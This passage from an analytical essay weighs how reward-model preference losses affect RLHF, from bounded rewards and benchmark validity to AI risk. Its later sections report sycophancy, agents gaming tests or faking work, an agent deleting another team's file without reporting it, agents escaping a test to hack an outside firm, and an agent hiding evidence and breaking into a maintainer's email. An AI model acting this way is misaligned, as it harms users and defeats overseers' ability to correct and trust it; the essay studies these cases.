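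The simplest protection is to limit how high the reward can go. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but they did not test one. A developer could pass each score through the logistic function σ and maximise

(average of σ(r)) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Every reward then lies between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β). Suppose the starting policy gives a harmful response with probability one in a million. Even if that response scores 1 and everything else scores 0, its probability can't exceed 2.2% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05, it could reach 99.8%, so the limit keeps the harmful response rare only if β is large enough.

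The developer must bound each reward before averaging. If the developer bounds the average instead, and the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can nearly reach the maximum by giving a few extremely overrated responses. Kwa and colleagues show that the best policies then improve very little on the starting policy's true reward.

Bounding adds almost no computation, but it compresses the differences between good responses. Scores of 5 and 8 become 0.993 and 0.9997, so a gap of 3 shrinks to about 0.006. If most of the policy's responses score in this range, the reward variance is low and training slows down, as Razin and colleagues' results predict. Bounding also can't correct a reward model that ranks responses in the wrong order.

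### How much protection comes from the preference loss?

These results support the objection that the preference loss matters less than the safeguards around it. Xu and colleagues raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.2% with a KL penalty, and Ono and colleagues raised one policy's win rate from 21% to 60%, both without changing the reward model. The pessimistic and Bayesian methods both keep the log loss and add to it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the reward model and the amount of data also affected the peak, even though the loss stayed the same.

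The objection is weaker for DPO, where the preference loss acts on the policy directly. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, summaries from policies trained with the log loss collapsed, while those from policies trained with the squared loss stayed stable, so the choice of loss did much to prevent collapse.

Even with a separate reward model, the loss affects how well the safeguards work, because it helps determine the size of the errors that the KL penalty has to contain and the variance that training depends on. If a loss multiplies every reward by the same factor, Ono and colleagues' adjustment is unaffected because ε grows by that factor too, but uneven scaling can change which updates the adjustment reverses. The pessimistic and Bayesian objectives are also preference losses in a broad sense, since they change how the reward model fits the comparisons. These studies show that safeguards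 can improve on the log loss, but none of them replaced the log loss while keeping the same safeguard, so they don't show whether another basic loss would do better.

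## Testing whether a new loss is better

To learn whether a new loss beats the log loss, a developer has to train reward models that differ only in their loss, then train policies on each. Most published comparisons leave out part of this, so a gain that seems to come from the loss may have another cause.

### A fair test

The reward models should start from the same base model (the language model that training turns into a reward model) and learn from the same comparisons with the same compute. If the new loss also uses ratings of how strong each preference is, the loss it is tested against should use them too, for example by giving strong preferences more weight. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the ratings rather than the loss.

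Each loss also needs its own tuning, because a loss that changes the size of the gradient changes the best learning rate. In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained nine reward models with the log loss on the same data and base model, varying only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The models' scores ranged from 49.8% to 63.5%. A well-tuned new loss could therefore beat a badly tuned log loss by more than ten percentage points even if the two losses were equally good. The developer should give each loss the same number of tuning trials and choose its settings using comparisons kept out of the final test.

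A reward model's score also depends partly on chance. Two of Malik and colleagues' reward models had the same listed settings but scored 60.0% and 59.1%. Many claimed improvements are about that size, so the developer should use several random seeds to train reward models with each loss.

The next step is to measure accuracy on new comparisons. If two reward models judge the same 2,000 pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose the model trained with the new loss is right on 60 of those pairs and the model trained with the log loss is right on the other 40. The new loss then leads by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of √100/2,000, or half a point. The lead is only two standard errors, and this doesn't include the variation between random seeds.

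Accuracy ignores the size of the reward gaps, so the developer should also check calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it predicts an 80% preference, people choose the favoured response about 80% of the time. The comparison is fairest if the developer first multiplies each model's rewards by the constant that gives the best predictions on separate data, since tuning β can undo uniform scaling. Any remaining miscalibration comes from uneven spacing between rewards, which β can't correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that better-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be more accurate, but the link was imperfect, so one measure can't replace the other.

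Finally, the developer should compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. At a fixed β, a loss that doubles every reward gap moves the policy further, and the developer could mistake the extra movement for a better reward. Comparing at only one divergence can also mislead, because one policy's quality may already be falling while the other's is still rising. Training at several values of β and plotting quality against divergence avoids both problems. Best-of-n sampling takes less compute and can serve as a first check. Keeping the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of about 1.8 regardless of the loss, but it tests only the order of the scores.

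The judge of the policies should be independent of the reward models. If the judge and a reward model both favour long answers, a policy that pads its answers will score well with both.

Training policies takes by far the most compute. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark took about 8 minutes, training it took 64 GPU-hours per pass, and one PPO run took 768 GPU-hours. At that rate, comparing two losses with three seeds each would take about 4,600 GPU-hours for a single value of β.

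### The first matched comparison

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use matched data to compare the log loss with regression, which fits numerical ratings. Three to five annotators rated both responses in each pair from 0 to 4, then chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

The researchers removed outlying judgments, then discarded the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. They dropped the 22% of the remaining pairs that had no clear winner, leaving 6,766 for training. The comparisons mostly agreed with the ratings but were more detailed. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

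All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Preference strength, from 1 to 3, was the multiplier in the scaled loss and the margin in the margin loss. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method | Trained from the base model | Trained from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4% | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% | – |
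| Log loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Log loss with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled log loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and the log loss work about equally well if the loss makes full use of the annotations. But how a loss uses the strength ratings also matters. The margin loss used the same ratings as the scaled loss, yet it did no better than the plain log loss when training started from the base model.

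On a test of 2,985 pairs, a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between regression and the scaled loss could easily be chance. The 1.2-point advantage of the scaled loss over the log loss is stronger evidence, but for each model the researchers used RewardBench to score four saved versions from a training run and reported only the highest score. This inflates all the scores and favours methods whose results vary more.

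The advantage also nearly disappeared when the researchers trained policies directly on the preference data. With DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a much larger difference. With the same reward model, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, 85.0. Some of that difference may reflect how far each policy moved from its starting point, which the researchers did not hold equal.

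### The same question with forty base models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of them, and averaged 13 points higher across all 40.

They describe the gap as much smaller for stronger base models and suggest that the two methods might therefore perform equally well at 70 billion parameters, as Wang and colleagues found. In their own results, however, the gap was larger on average for larger models. It averaged about 5 points for the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 17 points for the nineteen with at least 7 billion. It was 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, one of their examples of a strong model, but 28.2 for Falcon3-10B, the largest model they tested. The log loss did slightly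 better for two of the smallest models, which did badly with either method.

Training difficulties probably explain much of the gap. Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the log loss. They trained with it for a single pass through the data, which allowed only about 106 updates, and the first 20 were a warm-up. They trained with regression for two passes, and also searched for the weighting of its five ratings that best matched human preferences on a validation set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 68.7% with the log loss and 83.2% with regression. Yet Malik and colleagues trained a Llama reward model of the same size with the log loss on other data, and it reached 89.3% on the same benchmark. Regression looks like the safer choice for a small dataset that has ratings, but Ahrabian and colleagues didn't show that it would still do better with more data or better tuning.

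### Do data and base models matter more?

Many practitioners would object that time spent on the loss would be better spent on data or the base model. Ahrabian and colleagues' results support this, since base models of 6 billion parameters or more scored from 72.2% to 88.1% with a regression loss and the same data.

The training data can matter as much as the loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* from over 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. They trained their conventional reward models with the scaled loss and the same 70-billion-parameter base model, so differences between these models come mainly from the data. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where some wrong answers differ from the right one by a single word, and some are longer or better formatted.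 Accuracy ranged from 73.5% after training only on programming comparisons to 82.4% after training only on the multilingual ones.

That cuts the error rate by a third, whereas replacing the log loss with the scaled loss in the earlier study cut it by 14%. Training on every subset together gave 78.5%, so more data did not always help. More relevant data did not always help either, as the model trained only on programming comparisons did worse on RM-Bench's programming questions than one trained only on science. Annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark measures only correctness.

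In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of choices in one setting. They treated an existing 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality, used it to label the training data, and measured how often it scored the trained policy's responses above the starting policy's. Two of their losses push the policy's log-odds towards the same target, which is set by the gaps between the reward model's scores. One uses the squared error, and the other compares probabilities in the same way as the log loss. The table shows win rates with four responses per prompt.

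| Loss, responses and source of rewards | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, fixed responses, true judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Log-type, fixed responses, true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Squared, new responses during training, true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Log-type, new responses during training, true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Log-type, new responses during training, learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

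The log-type loss scored higher in every matched comparison, by between 0.7 and 10.1 points. Sampling new responses during training raised its score by more than 8 points. Replacing the true judge with a learned reward model lowered the score by 21 points for the smaller policy and 33 for the larger one. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

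These losses trained the policy, not the reward model, so the experiment does not directly show which loss a reward model should use. The drop of 21 to 33 points reflects everything that made the learned reward model worse than the judge, including its data, base model and preference loss. A better preference loss could reduce the drop, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues did not test different ways of training the reward model. Each 70B figure comes from one run.

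They also tracked scores on MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test, but the scores fluctuated too much to distinguish two training datasets whose effects on the judge's reward were clear. A developer who relies on a noisy benchmark can miss a real difference between losses.

On this evidence, the objection is largely right about priorities, and a developer with a weak base model or unsuitable data should fix those first. But a developer can often change the loss without collecting new labels, so a new loss is worth testing afterwards. The developer should test it on their own data and base model, because the ranking of losses may depend on both. The benefits of better data and a better loss can also depend on each other. For example, the scaled loss needs annotators to record how strong each preference is.

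### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the policy

With a trustworthy benchmark, a developer could compare losses without training a policy for each one. RewardBench 2 is one of the more careful attempts. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. In five of its six subjects, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth uses prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

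Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts performance in two uses of a reward model. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the response the reward model picked from 16. The benchmark and this use are similar, since both involve picking the best response from a small group. Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

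| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good models related to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor models related to the policy | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different version of Llama | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models but could not rank the good ones. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, was the best of the 17 at picking responses but barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should start from the same line of models as the policy. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

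Part of the mismatch arises because a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses written by many models, while PPO uses the policy's own responses, which change during training. PPO training also depends on the size of the reward gaps and pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and ordinary accuracy measures neither of these effects. The flat results among good reward models may also be due to the researchers reporting each policy's best score across saved versions and settings. This hides any later collapse, so the experiment can't show whether a more accurate reward model delays overoptimisation.

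Other evidence is no more encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score trained the weakest of three policies:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Trained policy on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.8 |
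| English data | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Earlier Nvidia model | 70.7% | 80.7 |

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset. Answer length may also have affected the result. When the wrong answer was the longer one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If the language model that judges Arena-Hard also favours long answers, it may have given the policy trained with the English reward model a higher score because of this shared bias.

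Researchers are now trying to build benchmarks that better predict training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than other benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy for the same purpose, but its predictions are often weak. For now, benchmarks are useful for rejecting bad reward models, but they can't replace policy training when two losses score similarly.

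### Reward models that write critiques

Generative reward models are an alternative to changing the loss. They write a critique of one or more responses and then give a score or name the better response, instead of calculating a score directly. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their verdict matches the human label.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on annotators' written explanations in 2024, it scored 88.1% on RewardBench, below the 91.5% of a model trained with the ordinary log loss. Training it to give only the verdict raised the score to 90.0%. In the 2025 paper *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best generative model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for the best conventional one. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised this to 85.5%. But a single critique can take more than 100 times as much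 computation as a conventional score, which is a serious drawback when training a policy requires scores for many thousands of responses. The generative models also started from a different base model, one already trained to reason, so the gain may not come from the critiques.

A generative model can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, because a random choice between two responses is right half the time. Training that rewards only the verdict reinforces those reasons too. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of generative models' verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the policies trained with them. A score based on both the verdicts and the models' reasoning correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark.

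Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore reward the critique as well as the verdict. They use 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover. A third model marks each point as correct, missing or wrong. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, a critique with the right verdict earns

1 + λ × 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where λ sets how much the critique counts. With three correct points, one missing and one wrong, the fraction is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique. The log loss reappears in the training of the model that lists the points, which earns more when its lists give better critiques higher scores than worse ones.

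With a 12-billion-parameter model, removing the reward for critiques raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques, as judged by GPT-5.5, from 17.1% to 25.8%. Li, Wang and colleagues then used four generative reward models of this size to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps each. IFEval tests whether a policy follows precise instructions.

| Training of the reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
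|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Verdicts and agreement with human reasons | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Verdicts and similarity to human critiques | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH produced the best policy on all three tests and was the only method that improved the IFEval score. This is good evidence that better critiques can make a generative reward model more useful for training. However, the policies may have moved different distances from their starting point in those 100 steps. The comparison also included no conventional reward model, so it doesn't show whether a developer would get a better policy from critiques or from using the same computation for a larger reward model trained with the log loss.

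## How far better losses could reduce the risks of advanced systems

Hong and colleagues' last claim, that better losses may help people control the risks of advanced AI, needs more support than evidence that a loss trains better robots or summaries. It holds only if all of the following are true:

- The preference loss causes an error in the learned reward.
- A capable policy finds behaviour that exploits the error.
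- That behaviour does harm.
- A better loss would have prevented the error.

Experiments on overoptimisation show that policies exploit errors in learned rewards. Evidence that a better loss would reduce harm is harder to find, because errors also come from the labels, the data and the network, and because developers now train policies on many rewards that involve no preference loss. Both facts also limit the possible benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that rewards fitted to comparisons account for 30% of the expected harm from a system, the loss causes 20% of that portion, and a better loss would prevent half of what the old one causes. Changing the loss would then reduce the expected harm by 3%. If the first two figures were 60% and 50%, the reduction would be 15%.

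### How much training still relies on comparisons

InstructGPT's policy learned from a single reward model fitted to human rankings, but newer systems learn from several rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After the usual imitation stage, developers apply reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. They choose these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI does not say which signals come from comparisons, how much weight each one has, or which loss it uses to fit them. The side-by-side comparisons it mentions are for checking a finished update on a small group of users.

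Comparisons have probably become less important for training on tasks with checkable answers. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from 2022 to April 2025. They judge that RLHF works for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness but is "ill-suited" to multi-step reasoning, where a program can often check the result instead. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise contrasts an older recipe of imitation followed by RLHF with large-scale reinforcement learning for agents. But a survey of published methods doesn't cover what laboratories run in private, so it is unclear how much of the training at leading laboratories still depends on comparisons.

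The role of a preference loss depends on where the reward comes from.

| Source of the reward | Role of the preference loss |
|---|---|
| People compare two responses | Fits the reward model |
| An AI system compares two responses | Fits the reward model to the AI system's choices |
| Users give single responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | None, unless the developer turns the ratings into pairs |
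| An AI grader scores a response, often against a list of criteria | None in the scoring, though it may have shaped the grader's own training |
| A program runs tests or checks the final answer | None |

The loss still matters when an AI judge replaces human annotators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on AI feedback keeps the same mathematical structure, but the reward model now inherits the judge's blind spots.

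Replacing comparisons with tests also doesn't eliminate reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests as stand-ins for helpful conversation, competence and working code, and each can be satisfied without achieving the real aim. Wang and colleagues' survey sorts the resulting hacks by what the policy exploits. Some policies pad their answers or flatter the user. Others invent reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, exploit a judge's known biases, or tamper with the tests and logs meant to check their work. A preference loss can affect how much reward a policy earns for length or flattery, but it can't stop an agent from rewriting its own tests.

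### Recent failures and their causes

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is the best-documented failure of a reward signal in a widely used product. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said these changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

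Changing the weights can cause this kind of reversal even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the frank answer is about 55 times as likely as the flattering one under the first weights, and the flattering answer is about 7 times as likely as the frank one under the second.

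The preference loss could matter here because each signal's influence on the total depends on the size of its reward gaps. If the primary signal had been trained with a loss that put the frank answer 1.5 points ahead, that answer would still lead by 0.1 under the new weights. But if the loss only made every gap 50% larger, the developer could get the same protection by giving the primary signal more weight.

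OpenAI's account doesn't mention a loss function, so it leaves open whether one was at fault. It describes concerns about mental health, over-reliance and risky behaviour, but doesn't measure any harm. Its clearest lesson is about testing, because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

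Cheating by AI agents is harder still to trace to a preference loss. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of these tests, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

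The rates differ almost eightfold even among these three Google models, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of current training. Gray Swan doesn't explain the differences. The models may differ in size, data, training tasks and safeguards, and developers can often use automatic checks to reward tasks like these. The results also depend on what counts as cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts any action that breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the permitted scope. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

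In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents were trying to do well on the evaluation, but InternetUA doesn't link their behaviour to a learned reward.

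Wang and colleagues' survey describes evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead to deception and to gaming of human oversight. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in worse ways. If this happens often, an error in the reward could do damage far beyond the task where the policy first exploited it. Preventing such errors would then be more valuable, whatever their source, but this evidence doesn't show that preference losses cause many of them. The survey describes reward hacking under human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks.

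Cheating can also spread among agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. On a new problem with no shared record, agents whose teammates had got away with a cheat on the earlier problem cheated 70% of the time, against 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. A better loss might make the first cheat rarer, but once one agent has cheated, the others copy it from what they read, without any reward being involved.

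Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents provides rare evidence about what reduces such behaviour. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive production models. It suspects the decline came from updated training environments, the simulated tasks in which a policy practises. A developer could make such updates without changing any preference loss. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

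### Christiano's warning about training for scores

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

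Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects the warning to training. In her summary of the lectures, RLHF rewards a system for scoring highly but doesn't teach it to want to help, and systems are learning to game the grading as they become more capable. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

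This worry applies to any score, whether it comes from a reward model, an AI grader or a unit test. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* gives an example with no human judge. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, o1-preview wrote a script that copied the reference model and added random noise to imitate training. Nearly all the hacks in the essay came from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

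According to the summary of *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days after the lectures, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A better preference loss is one way to build a better grader, so on this view it could help for a limited time, as one measure among several.

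### The case for better losses

Supporters of the claim can point out that comparisons still suit the behaviour that automatic checks handle worst. A program can check a proof or run code, but it can't easily judge whether advice is right for someone in distress or whether an answer expresses uncertainty honestly. The GPT-4o update failed on these qualities. One reward model may also score millions of responses during training, so even a slight bias towards flattery can affect every conversation. Changing the loss costs little compared with collecting new labels.

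Reward models have also received less scrutiny than their influence deserves. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that outsiders tested finished language models heavily, while developers seldom released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. They trace part of the problem to RLHF's origins in control theory. An engineer who minimises a machine's energy use can define success exactly. RLHF applies the same mathematics to human values, assuming that people's preferences can all be measured and that a higher score means better behaviour. If these assumptions are shaky, the step that turns choices into scores needs more study than it has had.

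Tests of the finished system may become less informative too. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's remark that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A developer who can't rely on tests has more reason to want a guarantee about the training itself.

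*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay by a researcher finishing a doctorate at Oxford, sets out a programme for finding such guarantees. It argues that purely empirical methods can't give enough assurance for very powerful systems, and calls for numerical safety guarantees that rest on assumptions others can inspect. The programme aims to establish how similar a learned reward must be to the true one before it is safe to maximise, which learning methods are sure to reach that point, and how much data they need. It also covers how badly these methods fail when people don't choose as the method assumes, and how to optimise a reward whose possible error has a known limit.

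The numerical difference between two reward functions can be a poor measure of how similarly they rank policies. If a true reward always lies between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves every policy in the same order of average reward. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that never differ by more than 0.002 but rank all policies in opposite orders. A loss that guarantees numerically close rewards may therefore guarantee very little about behaviour. The programme aims to find a measure of distance that is small only when two rewards are alike in ways that matter to a policy.

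The essay also explains why rewards are likely to stay important. A chess program that learns only from human games can do little better than combine the best play of many people. To invent new strategies and far surpass human players, it has to search for moves that maximise something like a reward. If advanced systems go beyond human skill in the same way, someone will have to supply the reward and know whether to trust it. The author thinks that, with more attention, the field could have something like a mathematical theory of specifying goals within one to three years.

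This is the strongest support for the fourth claim, because a principled loss would be one component of such a theory. Yet one of the programme's own papers, the one Lukas summarised, proved that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The theory may be most useful for identifying what a loss can't guarantee, and so where developers need other safeguards.

### Which problems a loss can reach

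Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed 23 problems with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called 13 tractable, meaning better methods within RLHF could reasonably address them, and 10 fundamental, meaning a full solution would require something other than RLHF. Their list gives a rough measure of how much a better loss could fix. The table lists 11 of these problems and adds what a preference loss could do about each.

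| Problem | Casper and colleagues' label | What a better loss could do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators make careless mistakes | Tractable | Reduce the effect of wrong labels |
| A malicious annotator corrupts the data | Tractable | Limit the influence of each label |
| People can't judge difficult work | Fundamental | Very little |
| A policy can mislead people | Fundamental | Very little |
| Comparisons omit the strength of a preference | Fundamental | Use ratings, if the developer collects them |
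| One reward can't represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Reveal disagreement, but not settle it |
| Reward models generalise badly from correct labels | Fundamental | Favour some patterns over others |
| Policies exploit an imperfect reward | Fundamental | Limit the size of some errors |
| Policies learn the wrong goal from correct rewards | Fundamental | Nothing directly |
| Policies benefit from seeking power | Fundamental | Nothing directly |
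| Training makes responses less varied | Tractable | Keep reward gaps moderate |

Most of the other 12 concern the choice of annotators, the cost of good data, or the difficulty of reinforcement learning, and the loss has little effect on those. The choice of loss is not one of the 23 problems. In their formula for fitting a reward model, Casper and colleagues specify only "a suitable loss function". This fits Hong and colleagues' complaint that researchers had neglected the subject, but it would be just as likely if the loss were a minor source of risk.

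The survey recommends several safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous case in ten, only one case in 1,000 gets past all three. A better loss that halved the misses of one safeguard would halve the number of cases that get past all three. But safeguards that rely on human approval are not independent. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, so the evaluation tends to fail where the training does.

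### When people misjudge or are deceived

Fitting the labels more closely can't help if the labels are wrong. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The annotators saw only a flat image. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where the hand appeared to be grasping it. A reward model that predicted the annotators' labels perfectly would have fully rewarded this behavior.

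In another study in the same survey, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it optimizes for approval, so it can find answers that sound better than they are. Field reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lecture series in Toronto, said that producing answers people like doesn't ensure that a system is pursuing the goals they intended.

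Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a careful right one. The log loss gives the wrong answer a reward 0.85 higher. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained policy favours the wrong one by about 4,800 to 1. The squared loss with a target of 1 sets the reward gap at 0.4, which reduces the odds to 55 to 1. The policy still favours the wrong answer, and a developer could get about the same odds on this pair by keeping the log loss and raising β to 0.21.

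Changing the loss can correct the order if the developer has some better evidence. Imagine 100,000 labels on pairs like this one, of which 1,000 come from experts who always choose the right answer. Of all the labels, 69.3% still favour the wrong answer, so the right answer comes first only if each expert label counts for about 40 ordinary ones. A weighted loss can do this, but the developer must find experts who can't be fooled in the same way, which becomes harder as systems take on work that no human fully understands.

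Sometimes the problem is the form of the feedback. As Whitfill and Slocum's medical example showed, comparisons can favour the less valuable option even when every label is correct. In such cases, the developer needs to ask labellers a different question before the choice of loss matters.

### When the policy learns a different goal

Even a reward that is correct on every training example doesn't determine what the policy is trying to do. One policy might try to solve the user's problem, while another tries to do whatever its evaluator will approve. If the evaluator's approval always matches a real solution during training, the two behave identically and the reward can't favour either. Their behaviour differs only later, when the second policy meets an evaluator it can fool. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem and cite a hypothetical case in which a system trained with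 RLHF comes to pursue the process that delivers its rewards.

Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right goal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to adopt that goal. Choosing a preference loss is part of outer alignment. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* concedes that its programme does not help with inner alignment, and that inner alignment may be the bigger problem.

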